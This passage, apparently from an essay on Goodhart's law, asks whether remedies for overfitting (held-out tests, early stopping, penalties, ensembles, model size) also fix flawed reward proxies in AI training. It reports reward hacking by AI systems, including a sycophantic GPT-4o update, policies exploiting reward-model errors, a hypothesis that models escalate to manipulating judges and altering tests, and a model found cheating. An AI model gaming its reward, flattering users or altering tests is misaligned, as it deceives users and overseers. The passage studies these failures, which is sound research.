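Training favours models that score well on the training data partly by luck, so $e_{\text{train}}$ tends to be positive. The held-out cases had no influence on which model was chosen, so $e_{\text{held-out}}$ averages zero. Subtracting the held-out score from the training score therefore shows how much the model has overfitted.

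This works because both scores measure the same task in the same way. For the same reason, subtracting one score from the other removes the specification error. If raters overvalue confident answers by 10 points, they do so in both sets of data.

Held-out tests also fail to reveal causal mistakes and adaptation. The held-out pneumonia patients had received the usual care, and the lender's held-out records describe people who hadn't read the new rule. If the lender instead fit its rule to last year's borrowers and tested it on this year's, the test would show how people had responded to last year's rule, but not how they will respond to the next one.

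### Test sets that researchers used for years

If people keep choosing models by their scores on the same test set, those scores become a proxy that people optimize. Image-recognition researchers had done this for almost a decade with two labelled picture collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To find out how much this had distorted the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same picture sources and the same instructions for labellers.

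| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, an older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by much more than the sampling error of about 1 point, but the models ranked in almost the same order. The newest models tended to lose less than the older ones. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test pictures, the newest models would have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning.

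Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the ImageNet models almost exactly recovered their original scores. A small, unintended distribution shift therefore accounted for more of the drop in scores than years of reusing the test set.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) looked for the same problem in 120 prediction competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle randomly splits each competition's test set into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout, and Kaggle uses the private part only at the end to decide the winner. A model that had overfitted to the public part would do worse on the private one.

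Few competitions showed large differences. Among those scored by accuracy, the differences were typically under 1 percentage point, even for the highest-ranked entries. The exceptions usually had an obvious defect. One didn't split its data properly at random, another took its roughly 4,000 test examples from only seven people, and a third had just 90 public test examples.

The bound for a finite list of candidates helps explain why size mattered so much. Among competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most entries had 35,247 entries and 249,344 public test examples. If competitors had fixed all their entries in advance, the bound would put every public score within about 0.5 percentage points of the true accuracy. With 1,000 entries and 90 examples, it would allow errors of up to 24 points. Real competitors change their entries in response to their scores, so the guarantee doesn't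 strictly apply.

These test sets remained useful measures after they became targets, contrary to the popular version of Goodhart's law. But the competitors couldn't see or change the labels, so predicting them correctly was usually the easiest way to score well. Neither study examined whether the labels recorded what users of the models would want.

### Two reward models from two halves of the data

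Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a more demanding test of reward models than held-out comparisons. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against the first reward model and scored the results with the second.

The two reward models agreed early in training. Later, the second gave the policy's outputs lower scores than the first did, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

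This test detects some overoptimization that held-out comparisons would miss, because it scores the optimized policy's own answers. But it can't detect an error that both reward models share. Suppose an answer deserves a score of 1.0. Both models add 0.6 because the raters preferred confident answers, and the first model adds another 0.4 because of a chance pattern in its half of the data. The models then give scores of 2.0 and 1.6. The test shows a difference of only 0.4, although the first model's score is 1.0 too high.

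The two halves can also lack the same kinds of answer, so both models have to extrapolate and may do so in the same way. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are inconclusive because the two models may fail in correlated ways. They also had people compare the policy's answers from different stages of training. People preferred the later answers, but not by the amounts the reward models predicted.

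### An update that users liked

New human judges offer no protection if they apply the standard that the model was trained to meet. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the tests before release had generally looked good, and that the small share of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it.

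The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The users in the A/B tests were new, but they too were judging whether they liked the answers. Their approval showed that the gain had generalized, as it did with the new raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

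### Memorized problems and faulty tests

Overfitting and specification error can also occur in the same test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, with automatic tests that decide whether a model has solved each one. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of it, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

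Fresh problems would eliminate the memorization, but some of their tests would still be faulty if people wrote them the same way. At least 82 of the 500 original problems had faulty tests, so a model could write correct code and still lose up to 16 points.

The two faults can also reinforce each other. Suppose a test accepts only the original programmer's solution. A model that remembers that solution passes, while one that works out a different correct solution fails. Comparing scores on old and new problems would reveal only the part of the benchmark's error due to memory.

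### What early stopping needs to know

Early stopping reduces overfitting because engineers use the held-out error to decide when to stop, and that error is a better guide to the goal than the training error.

With a badly specified proxy, more data of the same kind gives no such guidance. The school that maximized hours of arithmetic could keep checking its timetable, but the hours would continue to rise after learning had begun to fall. To stop in time, the school would need to measure learning directly.

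That can be practical even when the goal is too expensive to use as the training target. The chatbot company could save 20 versions during training and have experts check 500 answers from each. This would take 10,000 checks, while training might involve scoring millions of answers. With 95% confidence, every version's measured accuracy would be within about 0.08 of its true accuracy.

Even a perfect measurement of the goal doesn't always give a useful stopping point. In the padding example, each extra unit of text lowers quality by 0.1 from the beginning, so it is best not to add any. The harm can also come later, after people adapt. By the time the government in the inflation example saw unemployment rise again, people would already expect high inflation, and ending the policy wouldn't immediately change their expectations.

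### A stopping rule from geometry

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a rule for stopping training in time without measuring the goal during training. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so we can picture a reward as a direction and the set of possible policies as a solid with flat faces.

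Optimization first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If this direction is less than 90° from the goal's, the goal improves too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can no longer go straight, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the goal.

The school that started out using only 30 of its 100 hours illustrates this if we simplify its goal. Suppose an hour of arithmetic is worth 1 and an hour of anything else is worth 2, but the school counts only arithmetic.

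| Stage | Arithmetic (the proxy) | Everything else | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| All hours in use | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| Nothing but arithmetic | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The school adds only arithmetic until it runs out of spare hours. After that, each extra hour of arithmetic must be taken from something else, which lowers the goal's value by 1.

The rule of Karwowski and colleagues looks at how much the proxy rises for each unit of distance that the policy moves. If $\eta_i$ is the list of frequencies for the $i$th policy, $R$ is the proxy reward restricted to directions in which policies can move, and $\theta$ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the goal, the rule is to stop at the first step where

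$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta \times \lVert R \rVert$$

The sine appears because a step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy could be at an angle of up to $\varphi + \theta$ to the goal. The step might lower the goal if this sum is more than 90°, which is the case when $\cos\varphi$ is less than $\sin\theta$. In the school example, the angle between proxy and goal is about 63°, and its sine is 0.89. The proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance while there are spare hours, but only by 0.71 once the school has to trade one hour for another. Since this is less than 0.89, the rule stops the school at 80 hours of arithmetic, where the goal is highest on this path.

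The school has to know $\theta$ in advance. If it believed the angle was at most 40°, the threshold would be 0.64, and it would continue until it had lost 20 points of the goal. A bound that is too high can make the school stop too early. If other subjects were actually worth 0.5 an hour, the angle would be about 27°, and a school that still assumed 63° would stop at a value of 90 when it could have reached 100.

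Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with randomly generated goals and proxies. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. But the rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

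They suggest estimating $\theta$ from factors such as the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the goal. The first method could badly underestimate the angle, because more comparisons provide no information about the angle between the raters' preferences and helpfulness. Expert judgements could be used to estimate the whole angle if the experts knew which answers were really helpful.

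### Success and failure that rise together

Measuring success directly may not reveal when to stop either, because a single measure can miss a harm that grows as the measure improves. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of three drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from images of an attempt whether the robot succeeded. For comparison, they also trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task.

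| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen Robometer's training working and had no reason to stop it.

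Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand, with an 85% chance of scoring a successful attempt above a failed one. But most failures involved little progress with any drawer, so they were easy to recognize. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the chance was only 54%.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which DPO also uses. The formula weights each outcome by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Both outcomes therefore became more common, and the other failures became less common.

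As a rough illustration, suppose every attempt scored exactly the average for its type. With $\beta = 1$, success would rise to 23% and wrong-drawer failures to 18%. With $\beta = 0.5$, they would reach 30% and 23%. Optimizing more gently only slows the rise in wrong-drawer failures, and in the actual training they grew at every stage the researchers measured.

Whether the robot improved depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. If the harm equals the benefit of opening the right one, the gain and the loss roughly cancel. If the harm is twice the benefit, training with Robometer made the robot worse, and the untrained version may be the best of these. With much stronger optimization in a more restricted setup, the success rate itself eventually fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, but by then wrong-drawer failures were already dominant.

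The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of 120 attempts before training with Robometer to 24.2% of 120 attempts afterward, while the success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. Engineers let the untrained robot make a few hundred attempts, label the results, and see whether the reward model scores the harmful failures above the outcomes they could replace. In a second, cube-stacking task, the check correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-cube failures. These rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The check was right in all nine studies, although the researchers made two of the predictions after training. It works only if someone has thought of the harmful failure and can recognize it.

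### Data that can still help

More data reduces overfitting because sampling errors average out, but it helps with a bad proxy only if the new data contains information the old data lacked.

One useful source of data is the optimized policy itself. Bai and colleagues trained one chatbot using about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. They trained another using a dataset in which two thirds of the comparisons were between better answers, obtained by best-of-$N$ or from chatbots they had already optimized. People clearly preferred the second chatbot. Both datasets were the same size, so the advantage came from comparing answers more like those the new policy would give.

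A large dataset can be unhelpful if people were asked the wrong question, as happened in the same project. Bai and colleagues asked people to pick the more harmful of two answers in order to find dangerous behaviour. This taught the reward model what to avoid, but little about what a very good answer to a harmful request would look like. Some of the resulting chatbots told users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't have fixed the problem, so the researchers planned to ask people to pick the best answer instead.

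Better-informed judges can help far more than additional ones. With unlimited approval ratings, the bluffing chatbot, which helped 60% of the time, would always score higher than the careful one, which helped 78% of the time. If experts could tell which answers helped, they could check just 100 answers from each chatbot and correctly identify the careful one as more helpful more than 99% of the time.

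Causal mistakes and adaptation call for experiments, such as padding randomly chosen answers or trying out different rules.

### Repeated retraining

A company can keep collecting comparisons of its latest policy's answers, train a new reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, it adds

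$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

to the gold reward. Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Retraining gains $\beta d \ln k$ compared with a single round over the same distance. The $\alpha$ term doesn't change, so retraining would not reduce the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart.

The formula also implies that $k$ rounds could reach a peak $k$ times as high and $k$ times as far away as one round. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, one round peaks at a gold reward of about 1.4, and four rounds peak at about 5.4. The peak can't keep rising this way if there is a limit to how good an answer can be, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the total distance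 is the sum of the distances covered in each round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models and a gold reward model in place of people. After one round, strong optimization pushed the gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even far from the starting policy. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

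The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from its original version. Using only the latest comparisons or a mixed sample of fixed size worked less well. Part of the advantage probably came from having more data, since the full collection was four times as large by the fourth round.

Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what Gao's formula assumes, but it worked badly. Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair, and in the third and fourth rounds their average gold score never rose above zero. A better reward model may therefore not undo what a policy learned from a worse one. Shorter rounds might still work, since these runs kept optimizing well past the peak.

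In both papers the gold model supplies the new labels and also scores the result, so retraining can bring the proxy closer to the goal. If human raters supply the labels and like confident mistakes, each round of retraining could instead make the chatbot better at making them.

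## Regularization, ensembles, noise and model size

Engineers can also reduce overfitting without more data, by penalizing complicated models, combining several models, adding noise or changing a model's size. Whether any of these methods helps with a flawed proxy depends on why it reduces overfitting.

### When the simple answer is the wrong one

Regularization usually means adding a penalty for large parameters. A model needs large parameters to fit the accidental features of individual examples, while real patterns tend to be smoother. The penalty therefore removes more noise than signal.

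Suppose the school in the homework example fits a quadratic, which can represent the true curve, and adds to the average squared error a penalty of 0.01 times the square of the coefficient on $x^2$. The penalty shrinks the fitted curvature by almost two thirds. This can help when the data are noisy results from a few pupils, because some curvature may appear by chance, but real curvature shrinks by the same proportion. With perfect data from pupils who did up to an hour of homework, the quadratic without a penalty peaks at two hours, the correct amount for the school to choose. The penalized quadratic peaks at 4.7 hours, at which pupils learn less than they would with no homework. The penalized quadratic's predictions for held-out pupils are still typically off by only 0.012.

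The penalty pulls the quadratic toward a straight line, which is simpler but more harmful here. In the forum discussion of Gao's paper, the commenter who listed three gaps between proxy and intent doubted for a similar reason that regularization could fully solve Goodhart's law. The commenter argued that regularization fails if the simplest generalization from the training data is bad, or if the data is broken.

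A reward model needs knowledge of medicine, law and history to score answers by their correctness, but it only has to detect a confident tone to score them by confidence. If the two rules fit the comparisons about equally well, a preference for simplicity favours scoring by confidence. Random labelling errors are complicated because they have no pattern, but errors that all the raters share do have a pattern.

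### Penalties that work as prices

Sohl-Dickstein suggests a small charge for every email as an example of regularization outside machine learning. This might well reduce spam, but it would do so by making spam unprofitable, not by favouring simple explanations. At a tenth of a cent per message, someone who sends 20 emails a day pays 2 cents, and a spammer who sends a million pays $1,000.

Shrinking a formula's coefficients can also reduce how much people game it. In the earlier example from Hennessy and Goodhart, applicants each spent 0.5 on inflating a feature. If the statistician halved the feature's coefficient, they would inflate it half as much and spend 0.125 each. But her formula would then make too little use of a good predictor.

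An ordinary penalty on coefficients doesn't depend on which features are easy to fake. The robust rule in the Kenyan phone experiment accounted for this, because the researchers had measured how readily people changed each behaviour.

### Staying near behaviour that people have checked

The KL penalty in chatbot training is also called regularization. It is meant to keep the policy near answers on which the reward model is reliable, a rationale that has little to do with simplicity.

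Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The strength of the penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, so they compare its effect to early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so they left it out of their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

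A penalty that acts like early stopping can still prevent harm, but choosing its strength raises the same problem as choosing when to stop.

*Correlated Proxies* argues that the usual penalty measures the wrong distance. It recommends the chi-squared divergence, which for a single question is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

This is the square of the coverage factor in Tang and colleagues' formula, minus 1. Suppose $r$ is the correlation between proxy and goal under the starting policy, and we measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

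$$\text{gain in goal} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To prove this, we split the proxy into $r$ times the goal and a remainder uncorrelated with the goal. A policy at distance $\chi^2$ can raise any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. This limits how much of the proxy's gain can come from the remainder, and the rest must come from the goal.

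If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1, the goal must rise by at least 0.5 when $\chi^2$ is 1, and by at least 0.19 when $\chi^2$ is 2. When $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the goal may fall.

The proof doesn't depend on why the proxy is wrong, which is an advantage over the argument from simplicity. The remainder could be noise from a small sample or the raters' taste for confidence. The company does need to know how well the proxy correlates with the goal, which it can't learn from approval ratings alone. But it could estimate this by having experts check a few hundred of the starting policy's answers before training begins.

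The KL and $\chi^2$ divergences respond very differently to rare answers. Suppose a new policy gives a 1% probability to an answer that the old policy gave once in 10,000 times. The KL divergence is about 0.04 and $\chi^2$ is about 1. If the old policy gave that answer once in a billion times, the KL divergence rises only to 0.15, while $\chi^2$ rises to 100,000. A KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed because it grows so slowly as answers become rarer under the old policy.

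In tasks with many steps, *Correlated Proxies* also changes the penalty to compare how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action. A KL penalty usually compares the actions they would take in the same situation, but small differences in action can add up. For example, a policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time can leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

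It tested this in simulations with hand-written proxies, three of which appear below. The goal in the traffic simulation was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded average speed, so the cars the policy controlled blocked a motorway on-ramp. The pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions, and the glucose proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. In the chatbot task, a small reward model was the proxy for a larger one. Higher numbers are better.

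| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Nobody fitted the first three proxies to a sample, so their errors are purely specification errors, yet staying close to ordinary behaviour still prevented the collapse. The chatbot result is much weaker evidence for changing the divergence, because the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs. Each figure is also the median of five runs at the penalty strength that was best for the goal, and a company that can't measure the goal can't choose a strength that way.

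For the same reason, keeping a model close to existing practice gives some protection against causal mistakes. If the pneumonia project had required its model to stay close to the doctors' usual decisions, the hospital would have kept admitting asthmatics.

### Preparing for the worst goal

Methods that assume the worst about whatever the data leaves open are called pessimistic. A recent example is Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which considers every goal that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and trains the policy against the least favourable one. If $g$ is the gain in the proxy, the guaranteed gain in the goal is

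$$rg - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, this bound is 0.80, 0.20 and −0.24 for $\chi^2$ of 1, 2 and 4. It is never lower than the earlier bound, and it is much higher when the policy has moved only as far as its proxy gain required.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the method from *Correlated Proxies* in five environments. They trained for the worst case, but they also report higher average rewards and less variation across a range of correlations. If designers know which features matter but not how much, they can restrict Liu and colleagues' method to weighted sums of those features. The method then shows which weights would make the policy look worst, so the designers can judge whether those weights are plausible.

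The guarantee holds only if the real goal is among those considered. A designer who assumes a correlation of 0.8 when the true correlation is 0.3 has no protection. The correlation also doesn't limit the value of actions that the starting policy never takes, so the worst-case goal can assign them arbitrarily low value. A pessimistic policy therefore has to avoid these actions, even when some would be improvements.

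### What an average can remove

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions engineers combine. If $k$ models each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five models cuts the variance to a fifth of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can never bring the variance below half.

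Two groups tested ensembles of reward models in 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues used Gao's design with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

In best-of-$N$ sampling with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy. The improvement was about 75% when a quarter of the comparisons were deliberately mislabelled. Scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum, or with a penalty for disagreement among its members, produced no overoptimization in either case. The plain mean did overoptimize with noisy labels, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can pull up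 the average.

Reinforcement learning also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely, but a weight of 0.01 was enough with either of the cautious combinations. With a single proxy, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. This result is still more favourable to the KL penalty than Gao's.

Gao's design rules out errors from human raters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate answers was best.

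Models that shared a pretraining run had more similar errors, so the best ensembles combined different runs. In one best-of-$N$ test on summaries, a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the starting policy:

| Proxy used to choose | Share of prompts on which the chosen summary won |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
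| Five from different pretraining runs | 90% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization after reinforcement learning when they used a different language model as the judge.

They also found faults that every member of an ensemble rewarded. After training for helpfulness, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists, while about 8% of the answers in the comparisons were. Summaries became twice as long. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has less in it to get wrong.

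The lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so they don't simply reflect the raters' taste. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the policy to answers far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. An ensemble can't signal uncertainty about an error its members share. This is even clearer for errors in the labels, which every member learns to reproduce.

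### Cheaper ensembles and a newer guarantee

Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so later work looked for methods that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives the ensemble members a shared language model and a separate final layer each, then uses the lowest of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate a reward model's uncertainty without training an ensemble. Sharing most of a model saves compute, but the results on pretraining suggest that it also makes the members' errors more alike.

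Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the idea to DPO, which has no separate reward model. They divide the comparisons into disjoint parts, train a policy on each, and give every answer a probability based on the lowest that any of the policies assigns to it. Suppose three policies assign these probabilities, and ignore a correction that puts the policies on a common scale:

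| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 83% |
| Strange | 45% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Evasive | 5% | 45% | 35% | 5% | 8% |

Only one policy gives the strange answer a high probability, so it nearly disappears. To produce answers in these proportions, the method draws from one policy and randomly rejects some of the draws. It would keep 60% of them in this example, and fewer if the policies differed more.

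Barla and colleagues prove that, with finitely many prompts and answers, the resulting policy competes with any policy whose answers the data covers well, while ordinary DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover all policies. They also report improvements over DPO in models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. But the theorem assumes that people's choices follow the true reward, apart from random variation, so it covers errors due to limited data but not those due to a shared preference for confident but wrong answers.

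### Jitter, lotteries and secret rules

Adding random jitter to training inputs makes it harder for a model to memorize individual examples. For a straight line with slope $b$ and jitter $e$ of variance $s^2$, the average squared error becomes

$$E\left[(y - b(x+e))^2\right] = E\left[(y - bx)^2\right] + b^2 s^2$$

The extra term is a penalty on the slope, so jitter is a form of regularization and has the same limits. Jitter with a standard deviation of 17 minutes would halve the slope of the homework line, but the line would still rise, so the school would still set six hours.

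Sohl-Dickstein compares jitter with unannounced quizzes, but those work by changing what pupils gain from cramming. In the lender example, suppose each point of inflation costs an applicant 1 and a loan is worth 2. The lender stops announcing a cut-off and says it will choose between 5 and 7 by coin toss after people apply. An applicant with a true score of 3.5 would now have to spend 1.5 to reach 5, which gives only a 50% chance of a loan. That chance is worth 1, so the applicant doesn't inflate the score.

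| Cut-off | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Average spent on inflation, per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 5 or 7, by coin toss | 5% | 5% | 0.10 |

The lottery halves the waste but misjudges more applicants than a fixed cut-off of 7. If only half the applicants can inflate their scores, the lottery still halves the waste and misjudges about 10% of applicants, as few as the best fixed cut-off.

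The lottery works only because applicants know about it and change their plans, which isn't necessary for jitter to work. Secrecy works differently from both, by stopping people from learning which behaviour is rewarded. In the Kenyan experiment, the standard rule was more accurate when the app hid it, but this advantage disappears once people work out the rule.

Randomness can also expose a causal mistake, as when the chatbot company padded a random half of its answers. But randomness doesn't help if the measure leaves something out. For example, a school that gives unannounced arithmetic quizzes still rewards only arithmetic.

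### Larger models of the proxy

Statisticians used to advise choosing a model just large enough to capture the pattern in the data. Double descent complicates that advice, because error on new cases peaks near the size at which a model can just fit every training example, then often falls again as models get larger.

A small calculation shows why the peak can disappear. Suppose a model has one parameter and one training example, with an input of 0.1 and a label that is off by 0.1. To match the label, the parameter has to be off by 1, so the prediction for a new case with an input of 1 is also off by 1. If the model instead has 100 inputs, each equal to 0.1 in the training example, the smallest parameters that fit the label are each off by only 0.01. For a new case whose inputs are randomly 1 or −1, these errors mostly cancel, and the prediction is typically off by 0.1.

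Sohl-Dickstein's models differ for a similar reason. Only one 10-parameter curve fits his 10 points, however wildly it swings, but many 10,000-parameter curves fit them, and some of those are smooth.

A large model can fit its training labels without doing badly on inputs between the training examples, which addresses sampling error. A larger reward model has the same advantage, and Gao's larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. But if the labels favour confident mistakes, a larger reward model will learn that preference more accurately.

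### Larger optimizers

Enlarging the policy is a separate change, because it affects the search for high scores but not how those scores are defined. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxies. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to overoptimize sooner, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. They tested only these two sizes and caution that a trend might appear over a wider range.

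Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found a different pattern in 2022 with misspecified rewards in simulated environments, including the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks above. According to Coste and colleagues, some proxies were harmless with low-capacity policies, but higher-capacity policies exploited them. Gao and colleagues report that the change was abrupt in some environments.

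The two findings may be compatible. A traffic policy has to discover and carry out a plan such as blocking an on-ramp, which a weak policy may never manage. Both of Gao's language models could probably already write the kinds of answers that a reward model overrates, so extra capacity may have added few new exploits.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. They expect it to progress from surface features such as length to fabricated reasoning, then to manipulating the judge and finally to altering the tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, which fits the hypothesis. But that model differs from its predecessors in training as well as capability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

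Sohl-Dickstein hopes that enough capacity would remove the conflict between proxy and goal. This is reasonable for his classifier, because one model can label both the old and the new pictures correctly. But more capacity would not remove the conflict for the school that counts only arithmetic. If the school had 200 hours instead of 100 and spent them all on arithmetic, learning would rise from 10 to 14.1. Dividing the hours evenly would produce 14.1 with 100 hours and 20 with 200, so the loss from using the wrong proxy would grow from 4.1 to 5.9.

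Reducing the optimizer's capacity limits the damage whatever the proxy's fault, as stopping early does, and it gives up the same gains.

### Each remedy against each failure

| Remedy | Sampling error | Wrong specification | Causal intervention | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Reveal it | Miss it unless they measure the goal | Miss it unless they include the intervention | Miss it unless people have responded to the rule under test |
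| Early stopping | Reduces it | Limits harm if someone measures the goal or can bound the proxy's error | Useless if the intervention is harmful from the start | Often too late |
| More data | Cures it | Helps only with better labels | Helps only if it comes from experiments or adds knowledge of causes | Helps only if it shows responses to new rules |
| Regularization | Reduces it by favouring simplicity | Simplicity can make it worse; staying near checked behaviour limits harm | Staying near usual behaviour limits harm | Smaller coefficients can make gaming less profitable |
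| Ensembles | Reduce independent errors | Keep errors that the labels share | Keep correlations that mislead every member | Don't help if all members learned from the old population |
| Noise | Jitter reduces it | Doesn't help | Random assignment can reveal the true effect | Lotteries and secrecy can reduce gaming |
| Model size | A larger proxy model often reduces it | A larger proxy model copies it; a stronger optimizer may exploit it more | Doesn't reveal which correlations are causal | Doesn't reveal how people will respond |

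## Whether the analogy misleads as much as it helps

Most remedies for overfitting either do nothing about a proxy's other faults or help for a reason that has little to do with overfitting. The analogy could still be useful in other ways, but that depends partly on how the two failures are related, and people who compare them disagree about that.

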